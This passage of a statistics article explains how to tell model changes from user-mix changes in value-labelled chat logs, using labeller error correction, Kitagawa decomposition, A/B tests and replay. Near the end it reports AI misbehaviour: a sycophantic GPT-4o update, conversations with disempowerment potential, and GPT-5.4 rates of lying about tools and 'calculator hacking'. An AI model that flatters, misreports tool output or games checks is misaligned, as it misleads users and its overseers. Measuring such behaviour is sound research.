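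Human labels from each version provide estimates of the labeller's sensitivity and specificity on that version. The *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, then solves the error formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This gives (0.0258 − 0.01)/0.79, or 2%, for the old version and (0.0356 − 0.02)/0.78, also 2%, for the new one, so the false rise disappears. If the analyst used the old version's error rates for both, the new version's corrected rate would be (0.0356 − 0.01)/0.79, or 3.24%, and the correction would increase the false rise from 0.98 to 1.24 percentage points.

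Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language-model judges and derive its standard error, which is the square root of

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁ ] / J².

*p* is the observed rate in *n* conversations, θ is the corrected rate, *q*₁ is the sensitivity and *q*₀ is the specificity. The human labels include *m*₁ conversations with the value and *m*₀ without it. Adding machine-labelled conversations shrinks only the term with *n*, so the number of human labels soon limits the precision. Dividing by J² makes the correction very unstable when the labeller is poor.

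*Prediction-powered inference*, which dates from 2023, starts from the human labels and uses the labeller to make them more precise. A refined version called PPI++ estimates the true rate as

human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (labeller's rate in all conversations − labeller's rate in the labelled sample).

Suppose humans find caution in 2.2% of 1,000 conversations with the new version. The labeller marks caution in 3.9% of the same conversations, but in only 3.56% of the full 100,000. The small sample probably contains slightly more caution than the full set, so the estimate should be lower than 2.2%. To adjust it, we subtract the 0.34-point difference multiplied by λ, a number that is larger for a more accurate labeller. Here the best value of λ is about 0.45, which gives an estimate of 2.05%.

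The table shows each method's average estimate of the change in caution when the true change is zero. Each version has 100,000 conversations and 1,000 human labels on randomly chosen conversations.

| Method | Average estimate, in points | 95% margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller alone | +0.98 | ±0.15 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±1.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 0 | ±1.5 |
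| PPI++, separate human samples | 0 | ±0.9 |

Using the labeller alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on the wrong number. Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the labeller. This agrees with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), which, according to Fiedler, found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan-Gladen for yes-or-no labels.

### Can two versions share one set of human labels?

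Human labels are expensive, so evaluators may want to measure an automated labeller's error rates once and reuse them for every release. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid under this reuse even if the true rate differs between releases, provided that the labeller's errors depend only on the true label. They argue that other methods, including prediction-powered inference, can become biased when the human-labelled sample differs from the data under study.

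Fiedler tested the assumption on Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Maths (true lead 0.3) | Biology (true lead 4.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
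| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate human samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

Correcting with shared error rates made both comparisons worse than not correcting at all. PPI++ did best in maths. In biology it got the direction right, but its interval did not contain the true lead. No method worked well where the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

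Fiedler recommends comparing J between models before sharing error rates, but warns that equal values aren't enough. In maths, the 95% interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a confident wrong answer. J can also stay the same when the rate of false marks changes. If the labeller's sensitivity on the new version were 81% and its specificity 98%, J would be 0.79, the same as for the old version, but the observed rate of caution would still rise from 2.58% to 3.58%. Sensitivity and specificity therefore need separate checks. If two releases have noticeably different writing styles, it is much safer to use a separate human-labelled sample for each.

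Better judges haven't removed the need for human labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimated the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines, using GPT-6-Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as judges. Its method needed 616 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best competing method. Without any judge, the usual formula requires about 380 human labels for that width. The paper's method needs more because its intervals remain valid however often the analyst checks the results.

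Privacy limits make it harder to get human labels for chat logs. If reviewers can read only conversations that users submitted as feedback, corrections based on their labels are reliable only if the automated labeller makes the same mistakes on ordinary traffic. Checking hundreds of values this way would also take a lot of work, so it makes sense to start with the few shifts that an analyst intends to publish.

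### When the list of values changes

If a labeller makes up its own labels, a change in its word choice can look like a shift in the model's values. In Huang and colleagues' data, "technical competence" appeared in 6.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's subjective conversations. For 3.5 Sonnet it was outside the top ten, at no more than 5.4%. "Technical excellence" was in the top ten for both models. The newer model may really have shown more competence, or its wording may have led the labeller to choose one near-synonym more often. Merging near-synonyms before comparing the models removes this uncertainty.

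When task categories are rebuilt for each version, their boundaries can shift, just as those of a rebuilt value tree can. To compare models on similar work, Huang and colleagues built task clusters separately for each sample and then matched them. One software cluster covered "systems engineering" and its counterpart covered "technical debugging", so the two may contain different kinds of conversation.

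A fixed list avoids both problems but can miss new values. Anthropic's 2026 comparison covered Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but its list of 339 values came from the 2025 study of older models. If a newer model expresses a value the older ones never did, the labeller has to leave it out or record it under the nearest heading. The profile could then look stable even though the model's values had changed.

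An analyst can compare versions using the fixed list and also have a labeller write free labels for a few thousand conversations from each version. Free labels that fit nowhere on the list are candidates for the next edition. When the list changes, labelling the same conversations with both editions shows how much of any difference comes from the list. If caution appears in 5% of those conversations under the old edition and 6% under the new one, a rise from 5% to 6% between a release labelled with the old edition and one labelled with the new is no evidence that the model changed.

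## Did the users change, or did the model?

A value's rate can change even when the labels are perfect and the model stays the same. People who ask about a divorce get emotional validation far more often than people who ask about a database, so the overall rate rises when questions about divorce become more common. In general,

overall rate = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of conversations × the rate within the task).

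Each task's share of conversations describes the user mix, while the rates at which values appear within tasks describe the model, as long as each task contains the same kinds of conversation in both periods.

In this invented example, every conversation is about either advice or coding.

| | Share, old version | Rate of emotional validation, old version | Share, new version | Rate of emotional validation, new version |
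|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 20% | 40% | 35% | 36% |
| Coding | 80% | 5% | 65% | 6% |
| All conversations | 100% | 12% | 100% | 16.5% |

Emotional validation became more than a third more common overall, but the new version offers it less often to people who want advice and only slightly more often to people who write code. If the coding rate had fallen to 4%, the overall rate would still have risen, to 15.2%, even though the model would have validated people less often in both tasks. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

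### Kitagawa's decomposition

In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such a change into two parts. Demographers wanted to know, for example, how much of the gap between two populations' death rates came from differences in age.

For one task, let *s* be its share of conversations and *r* the rate within it, with 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. The task's contribution to the overall rate changes by

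*s*₁*r*₁ − *s*₀*r*₀ = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × (*r*₀ + *r*₁)/2 + (*r*₁ − *r*₀) × (*s*₀ + *s*₁)/2.

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the mixed terms cancel. The first part is the change in a task's share times its average rate, and the second is the change in its rate times its average share. The sum of the first parts over all tasks is the effect of the mix, and the sum of the second parts is the effect of behaviour.

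In the example, the average rates are 38% for advice and 5.5% for coding. Advice's share rose by 15 points and coding's fell by 15, so the change in the mix contributes 0.15 × 38 − 0.15 × 5.5, or +4.9 points. The average shares are 27.5% and 72.5%, so the change in behaviour contributes 0.275 × (−4) + 0.725 × 1, or −0.4 points. The change in the mix therefore accounts for slightly more than the whole rise of 4.5 points.

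With 5,000 independent conversations per version, the estimate of −0.4 points for behaviour has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

In 1973, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a similar method for studying wage gaps. They fitted one regression for each group, predicting wages from characteristics such as education. The *explained* part of the gap comes from differences in the groups' characteristics, and the *unexplained* part comes from differences in how those characteristics affect wages in each group. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, prove that Kitagawa's method is a special case. The two agree exactly when the outcome is yes or no, the characteristics are non-overlapping categories, the regression is an ordinary linear one, and both methods use the same reference. The regression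 coefficients are then the rates within each category.

When applied to value profiles, the regression version can include characteristics that aren't categories, such as the length of the user's first message. But it gives the same result as Kitagawa's method only if it has a separate term for every category. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies both methods to the same change and doesn't treat the results as interchangeable, because its regression is coarser than its grid of occupations, industries and seniority levels.

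Kitagawa's version needs only the shares and rates, not individual records. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that this helps when privacy is a concern. A company could publish each task's share and each value's rate within that task, and outsiders could do the decomposition without seeing any conversations.

A task can also strongly predict a value without explaining any of the change in it. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* makes this point about poverty. Race may strongly predict who is poor, yet explain little of the difference in poverty between two years if the racial composition hardly changed. Similarly, advice chats contain far more emotional validation than coding chats, but the task mix would have contributed nothing to the change if the split had stayed at 20/80.

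### How fast the user mix changes

A 15-point change in a task's share is large but realistic. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied about 175,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. The table compares the first ten days with the last ten.

| Purpose of the conversation | First ten days | Last ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% |
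| Gathering information on a more complex subject | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Finding a website | 5.3% | 1.7% |

Hicke and Tomlinson also followed about 12,000 people from what was probably their first conversation, and found that their habits hardly changed. Most of the shift came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones. An analyst with user identifiers could therefore remove much of the change in the mix by comparing only people who used both versions, but the result would not apply to new users.

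Claude's user mix has changed too. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that education and science had grown as a share of Claude.ai use over the previous eight months, while the models improved, new features appeared and the user base broadened. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that use had become more varied since November 2025. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of traffic in three months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Some coding work was also moving from the chat app to the API. A profile based only on the chat app would then show fewer of the values associated with coding, even if every programmer got the same answers as before.

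Expansion into a new country may change the mix even more. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts in WildChat using MAUVE, which measures how similar two sets of texts are. A score near 0 means they are very different. Prompts from different periods between April 2023 and May 2024 scored 0.54 on average, while prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05.

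### Standardisation and the choice of mix

*Standardisation* applies both versions' rates to one fixed user mix. Any remaining difference is in the models' behaviour, but its size and even its direction can depend on which mix is used.

| Reference mix (advice/coding) | Old version | New version | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/90 | 8.5% | 9.0% | +0.5 |
| 20/80 (old mix) | 12.0% | 12.0% | 0 |
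| 35/65 (new mix) | 17.25% | 16.5% | −0.75 |
| 50/50 | 22.5% | 21.0% | −1.5 |

All four rows are correct. The new version validates coders more and advice-seekers less, so whether it validates people more overall depends on who is using it. Kitagawa's −0.4 is the average of the results for the old and new mixes. She also proposed a three-part breakdown, which gives +5.25 points for the change in mix at the old rates, 0 for the change in behaviour at the old mix, and −0.75 for the interaction between them. The interaction is negative because the validation rate fell for advice, which grew as a share of use, and rose for coding, which shrank.

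Real data can produce such reversals. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) applied the Oaxaca-Blinder method to deaths among men and women in intensive care. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher. With women as the reference group, differences in the patients' condition at admission accounted for 2.1 points of the gap. With men as the reference group, the same differences should have made men's death rate 0.7 points lower, though this figure was not statistically significant.

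Quintero and colleagues repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients. At least one part of the decomposition changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a much more flexible pretrained model. Only 2 of the reversals with linear regression and 19 of those with TabPFN were significant at the 5% level, so noise probably explains many of the others. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting the result for both reference groups, and warn that averaging two results with opposite signs hides the disagreement.

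For a new release, an analyst can choose the mix based on the purpose of the comparison. The old mix shows how the change would affect people who were already using the model, and the new mix shows how today's users would have fared with the old version. For a long series of releases, a single fixed mix is best because the differences between successive releases then add up to the difference between the first and the last.

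### How finely to divide the tasks

Suppose the advice chats in the example are of two kinds.

| | Share, old version | Rate, old version | Share, new version | Rate, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship advice | 10% | 60% | 14% | 60% |
| Career advice | 10% | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| Coding | 80% | 5% | 65% | 6% |

The totals for advice are still 40% for the old version and 36% for the new one, but the rate didn't fall for either kind of advice. The total fell because career questions, which call for less emotional validation, became a larger part of the advice chats. With these three categories, the mix contributes +3.8 points and behaviour +0.7, so the behaviour effect has changed sign. Splitting coding into beginners' questions and professional work might remove the remaining 0.7.

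Finer categories reduce this problem but leave fewer conversations in each. If an analyst divides 5,000 conversations among 2,000 tasks, the average task has 2.5 conversations, and many tasks appear with only one of the versions, so the analyst can't compare rates between versions for those tasks. The analyst has to merge them with other tasks or drop them. If the analyst drops them, the result applies only to the tasks that remain.

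One safeguard is to repeat the calculation with coarser and finer task categories. If behaviour contributes about +2 points with 10, 50 and 200 categories, the result probably doesn't depend on the categories. If the estimate keeps shrinking as the categories get finer, differences within the categories probably explain some of the remaining estimate. As with the value tree, the analyst should choose the level of detail for the main result in advance.

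### Reweighting and regression

*Reweighting* gives each conversation with the new version a weight, so that the weighted conversations match the old mix of tasks. The weight is the task's old share divided by its new share, which is 0.57 (0.20/0.35) for an advice chat and 1.23 (0.80/0.65) for a coding chat. The weighted rate for the new version is 12.0%, the same as with standardisation to the old mix.

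When there are many variables, a grid of every task, language, country and message length would be mostly empty. The analyst can instead train a classifier to estimate, from the user's side of a conversation, the probability that it came from the old period. If the samples from the two periods are the same size, the weight for each new conversation is that probability divided by the probability that it came from the new period, so new conversations that look typical of the old period count for more.

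Reweighting becomes unreliable when the two groups barely overlap. If advice had fallen from 20% of conversations to 1%, each remaining advice chat would get a weight of 20. A sample of 5,000 conversations would then be about as informative as 1,080 unweighted ones, and a few unusual advice chats could determine the result. If nobody asked for advice any more, reweighting could not make up for the missing conversations. Someone who reports a reweighted result should also report the largest weights.

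*Regression adjustment* adds terms for the task, language and other variables to the logistic regression for each value. It works better with small categories because it assumes they follow a common pattern, but that assumption can be wrong. A model with a single term for the version assumes that the odds of emotional validation change by the same factor in every task. In the example, the log odds fell by 0.17 for advice and rose by 0.19 for coding. With 5,000 conversations per version, the single term would be about −0.03, which suggests almost nothing changed.

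To avoid this, the analyst can give each task its own version effect, use the fitted model to predict the rate for every conversation under both versions, and average the predictions over the chosen mix. A regression can also mislead if it assumes a straight-line relationship. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-Attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* warns that the usual Oaxaca-Blinder method makes this assumption when the true relationship may be curved.

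These methods can adjust only for variables that someone recorded. Adjusting for the task alone is probably not enough, because people bring different needs to the same task. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot's most active users wrote more complex messages and did more professional work, even in their early conversations. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months had more successful conversations, even after Anthropic controlled for the task, model, country and type of use. If newcomers make up more of the traffic after a release, an analyst who adjusts only for the task could mistake the effect of their inexperience for a change in the model.

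### Mention shares need different weights

The formula at the start of this section works for conversation rates. For mention shares, each task's weight has to be its fraction of all value mentions, because a task with more mentions per conversation has more influence on the overall share.

Suppose a labeller finds six mentions of values in every advice chat and three in every coding chat. With the old mix, 100 conversations contain 120 mentions from advice and 240 from coding, so advice gets a weight of 33.3%, although it makes up only 20% of conversations. Emotional validation accounts for 6.7% of the mentions in advice chats (0.4 out of 6) and 1.7% of those in coding chats (0.05 out of 3). Weighting by mentions gives an overall share of 3.3%, which matches a direct count of 12 mentions out of 360. Weighting by conversations would give 2.7%.

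Even with the correct weights, the decomposition no longer separates changes in the users from changes in the model. If a new version gives longer advice and expresses nine values per advice chat instead of six, the weight for advice rises from 33% to 43%, although the same people are asking the same questions. The decomposition would count this as a change in the mix. Decomposing conversation rates is therefore better.

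### When the model changes its users

Adjusting for a variable assumes that the model didn't affect it, which is unsafe for anything that happens after the model's first reply. Suppose a new version asks people how they are feeling, and the share who talk about their feelings rises from 20% to 40%. Both versions express warmth in 60% of the conversations where users talk about their feelings and in 20% of the others. The overall rate of warmth rises from 28% to 36%, entirely because of the model, but an analyst who adjusts for whether users talked about their feelings will find no change.

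The model can affect the values that users express. In Huang and colleagues' data, the model expressed professionalism in 69% of the conversations in which the user did. Much of this overlap probably comes from the model responding to the user, but users can also pick up a value from the model, and a label for the whole conversation doesn't show who expressed it first. Anthropic's 2026 comparison adjusted for user-expressed values as well as for task and topic, so it may have removed part of the real difference between the models.

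Task labels can have the same problem. If someone asks how to deal with a difficult landlord and the model offers to write a letter, an advice chat becomes a writing task. The safest approach is to label the task, the topic and the user's values from the first message only. This loses some information, because people often reveal what they want later in the conversation.

Even a user's first message can depend on the model, since people learn from earlier conversations how to ask. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examines WildChat users who were used to GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4, and suggests that people may start exploring again when they switch to a new model. Conversations from the first weeks after a release may therefore be unrepresentative of later use, even if the same people are using the model for the same tasks.

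People also choose or leave a model because of its character. Suppose a new version is more brusque, and half of the people who came for advice leave. Advice then falls from 20% of conversations to 11%. If the rate of emotional validation stays at 40% in advice conversations and 5% in the rest, the overall rate falls from 12% to 8.9%. Kitagawa's method correctly attributes the whole fall to the change in mix, but the release caused that change. A study of how the model treats a given request should exclude this effect, while a study of how much emotional validation people get from the service should include it.

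Adjustment also can't fully correct for which users stay. People who keep using the brusque version may already have wanted less validation, and this may not be evident from their messages. Giving both versions the same conversation openings, or randomly assigning users to versions, avoids the problem.

### Was Claude 3 Opus more "values-laden"?

Huang and colleagues described Claude 3 Opus as more "values-laden" than the Sonnet models. They wrote that both Opus and its users expressed values at higher rates, and that Opus supported and resisted users' values more often. But people used Opus unusually often for academic papers and creative writing, so the researchers also compared the models within creative writing and within software development.

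The table shows how their labeller classified the responses. *Strong support* means building enthusiastically on the user's values, and *strong resistance* means refusing a request or actively promoting opposing values. The first column is the main 2025 sample.

| | Mostly 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong support, all subjective conversations | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
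| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Strong resistance, all subjective conversations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| No user values to respond to, all subjective conversations | 35.7% | 37.2% | 19.1% |
| No user values to respond to, creative writing | 12.1% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
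| No user values to respond to, software | 70.3% | 65.4% | 63.4% |

Overall, Opus strongly resisted users at least three times as often as the other models did, but in both matched tasks it did so less often than they did. Its extra resistance must come from other tasks, for which the researchers published no comparison. Opus may have been stricter in those tasks, or its users may have made more requests there that any Claude model would refuse.

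Opus gave more strong support than the mostly 3.5 Sonnet sample in creative writing and less in software, so the overall comparison depends on the mix of tasks. If these were the only two tasks, Opus would give more overall only when creative writing made up more than about 11% of conversations.

Opus's users also expressed values more often, but the mix of tasks seems to explain most of that difference. The share of conversations in which users expressed no values differs by 16.6 points between Opus and the main sample overall, but by only 4.1 points in creative writing and 6.9 in software.

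The weakest part of the claim is that Opus itself expressed more values. The percentages of conversations in which its ten most common values appear add up to 80.5%, compared with 125.8% for 3.5 Sonnet and 122.2% for 3.7 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the frequencies for Opus are lower overall. Opus might have expressed a wider range of less common values. The average number of values per conversation for each model would show whether it did, but they report only a combined average of 4.0.

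They base the claim partly on software development, where the top five values all have higher percentages for Opus. Helpfulness, for example, is at 17.5%, compared with 9.0% in the main sample. They don't say what these are percentages of. In the main sample, helpfulness appears in about 24% of subjective conversations, but its figure is only 9.0% for software and 3.9% for creative writing. These figures look more like shares of all value mentions, since helpfulness accounts for about 5.9% of mentions overall. If so, the higher percentages mean that the top five values made up a larger share of the values Opus expressed in software, not that Opus expressed values more often.

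The small size of the Opus sample could also have caused this. It had about a thirtieth as many subjective conversations as each of the other samples, so the privacy filter would remove many more of its rare values and raise the shares of the common ones.

The most robust finding is that Opus gave strong support more often in creative writing. But the labeller tended to overuse the "strong support" category when users asked for persuasive text, and the Opus cluster was built separately, so it may contain different kinds of writing. People may also have had particular reasons for still choosing Claude 3 Opus after newer models came out.

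The same tables show that helpfulness fell between the two Sonnets within both software (from 9.0% to 8.5%) and creative writing (from 3.9% to 3.3%). A change in how many people did each task therefore probably doesn't explain the whole fall, although changes within the tasks still could. A single list of tasks for all the models, with each task's share and the conversation rates within it, would make it possible to calculate how much of the fall came from the change in the mix of tasks.

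### A rise in potentially disempowering conversations

Sharma and colleagues had the same problem interpreting a year-long trend. They measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgments that aren't their own, or act against their values. For example, a model might tell a user, based only on the user's account, that their partner is manipulative and that they must leave. Disempowerment potential isn't an expressed value, but its rate also depends on both the users and the model.

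Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Part of the rise came from a change in subjects. Each of the six riskiest subject areas, which include relationships and health, grew as a share of the feedback. But the rates within these areas also rose, so this change can't explain the whole increase. In Kitagawa's terms, the composition and rate components were both positive.

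The part of the change that occurred within subjects could still come from the users. Signs of vulnerability, such as a personal crisis, also became more common. Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives became steadily harder over the year, but people may have become more willing to talk about their difficulties, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. Vulnerability is a poor variable to adjust for, because a more sympathetic model may encourage people to reveal it.

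A better model could also raise the rate of disempowerment potential, because people would have fewer basic mistakes to complain about. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves those complaints and nothing else changes, 50 of 800 conversations have disempowerment potential, and the rate rises from 5% to 6.25%.

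The timing of the increase roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Sharma and colleagues argue that a release alone can't fully explain it, because the increase continued over several months rather than happening all at once. A model update can cause a sudden change in answers even when the questions stay the same. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked models the same questions repeatedly and found such a change in GPT-4o's answers around 2 October 2024, when OpenAI switched to a newer version. But the answers of several Claude and GPT models also changed suddenly on 3 September, and known updates didn't clearly explain why.

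A gradual rise is weaker evidence that the model played no part, because people may move to a new model over several months, and the new model may change who uses Claude and how much they confide in it. Sharma and colleagues suggest this kind of feedback. In its summary of the study, Anthropic writes that "we can't pinpoint why" the rate rose.

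## What do experiments add to deployment data?

Anthropic couldn't tell whether its users or its models had raised the rate of potentially disempowering conversations, because both changed during the same year. An experiment can hold one of them fixed. A company can give two versions of a model to similar groups of users at the same time, or give both versions the same messages.

### Random assignment

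In an *A/B test*, a company runs both versions during the same weeks and assigns users to them at random. The two groups are then alike on average in every respect, including those nobody recorded, whereas statistical adjustment removes only recorded differences. If people with the new version receive emotional validation more often, neither the season nor a change in who uses the service can explain it, though sampling error and labelling mistakes still can.

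Companies usually assign whole users to a variant, according to *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021). They may assign a whole customer account when colleagues must share the same features, or single requests when they can't track users. A chat service can also assign each conversation separately. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) did this with variants of a software agent. One person could use several variants, but each conversation kept its variant if the person came back to it.

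People write their first message before they see a reply, so if the service assigns each conversation to a version separately and doesn't reveal which, the first messages are alike in both groups throughout the test. Any real difference in the first replies is then a change in the model's behaviour. If the service instead assigns each user to one version, this is true only of each person's first conversation. By the tenth, people have learned what their version does well or badly and may ask for different things, so the comparison includes their reactions to the model. People also react when conversations are assigned separately, but they all form habits from a mixture of the two versions, which may differ from the habits they would form with the new version alone.

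*When Both Sides Adapt* (Hannah Li, 2026) shows with an invented example that users' reactions can reverse a result. One hundred people use each version, and all first ask for a routine email. Those who get an unusable draft leave. Those who get a usable but generic one ask for another routine email, and those who get an excellent one trust the model with a difficult email.

| | Old version | New version |
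|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts, routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts, difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Excellent drafts, routine emails | 10% | 80% |
| Second requests, routine / difficult | 80 / 10 | 10 / 80 |
| Usable drafts, second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new version is at least as good at both tasks, but it averages 81.1% over the two rounds, compared with 86.7% for the old one, because people bring it harder work. Li calls the difference on identical prompts the *common-distribution effect* and the difference on the prompts each model attracts the *induced-distribution effect*. An A/B test that assigns users to versions estimates the induced-distribution effect.

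The same reversal could happen with values. If people trust a new version with more sensitive subjects, its answers may be more cautious overall, even if it is slightly less cautious than the old version on any given question. Whether the overall change or the change on a given question matters depends on the purpose of the study. Li recommends reporting what people asked for and the results within each task alongside the overall figure.

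The length of the test also affects the result. Analysts often discard the first days, when people are still trying out the new version. Li points out that this gives more weight to later prompts, where the two groups may have drifted further apart. A short test can miss slower changes in what people ask for, because those who learned from the old version not to ask for something may not discover for weeks that the new one handles it well.

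*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured users' reactions separately. One group saw a changed version of the search ads for months. A second group saw the same changed version, but Google picked new people for this group every day from those who normally saw the old one. Both groups saw the same ads on any given day, so a difference in how often they clicked came from what the first group had learned. Google could also give everyone the same version after the test and see whether the groups still behaved differently. Either design would show how much of a change in a language model's expressed values comes from users' new habits.

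A randomised experiment shows a model's effects only on the outcomes someone measures. In 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too readily. In the A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and offline tests of its behaviour also generally looked good. User approval is a poor test for flattery, but labelling the values expressed in the same conversations might have revealed the problem.

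### Replay and the two-by-two comparison

*Replay* takes the users' reactions out of the comparison. The analyst cuts a real conversation off after one of the user's messages and has each version write the next answer to what remains, called the *opening*. Because both versions answer the same openings, the user mix is identical, and comparing their answers in pairs also removes much of the noise.

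By replaying openings from two periods, an analyst can separate a change in behaviour from a change in the user mix without a list of task variables. The table shows the results a replay would give with a very large sample in the earlier invented example, where emotional validation rose from 12% to 16.5% and advice chats were about either relationships or careers.

| | Openings from the old period | Openings from the new period |
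|---|---|---|
| Old version | 12.0% | 15.85% |
| New version | 12.8% | 16.5% |

Ordinary deployment data contain only the 12.0% and 16.5% figures, and replay adds the other two. Within each column, the new version gives more validation than the old one, by 0.8 and 0.65 points, or about 0.7 on average. Within each row, the new openings raise the rate by 3.85 and 3.7 points, or about 3.8 on average. Unlike Kitagawa's method, replay gives these results even if nobody has thought to separate the two kinds of advice, because each opening keeps all its details. Replay does require the company to keep the old version running, or at least store its weights.

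Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) combined random assignment with replay in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They assigned 1,893 people to image generators and asked them to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts. The DALL-E 3 group came closer to the target than the group with the older DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a scale of image similarity. The researchers then replayed both groups' prompts on both models. The DALL-E 2 group's prompts scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3 than on DALL-E 2, so the model accounted for about half of the gain. The rest came from the prompts, which the DALL-E 3 group had made longer and more descriptive.

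Those better prompts gave no significant benefit on DALL-E 2. The estimated effect of the model is therefore 0.0084 with the old group's prompts and 0.0144 with the new group's. A replay that uses only openings from before a release can miss what appears after people adjust to the new model.

In this experiment, people were offered a cash bonus for the best pictures and adjusted within 25 minutes. People may adjust more slowly in ordinary use. In Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data, changes within individual users were only about a third as large as changes in the whole population.

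### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

The largest test of replay comes from OpenAI, which wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases of the GPT-5 series reasoning models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4). The study included only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, and left out business accounts, programming tools and chats with attached files.

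To forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour, researchers had it write the next answer in conversations begun with GPT-5.2. GPT-5 then graded each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or sexual material, and the others were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output. The share of bad answers was the forecast. After the release, the researchers graded real GPT-5.4 conversations the same way.

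The researchers registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's usual method, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right about all four. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

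The table shows some of the forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates, per 100,000 answers.

| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

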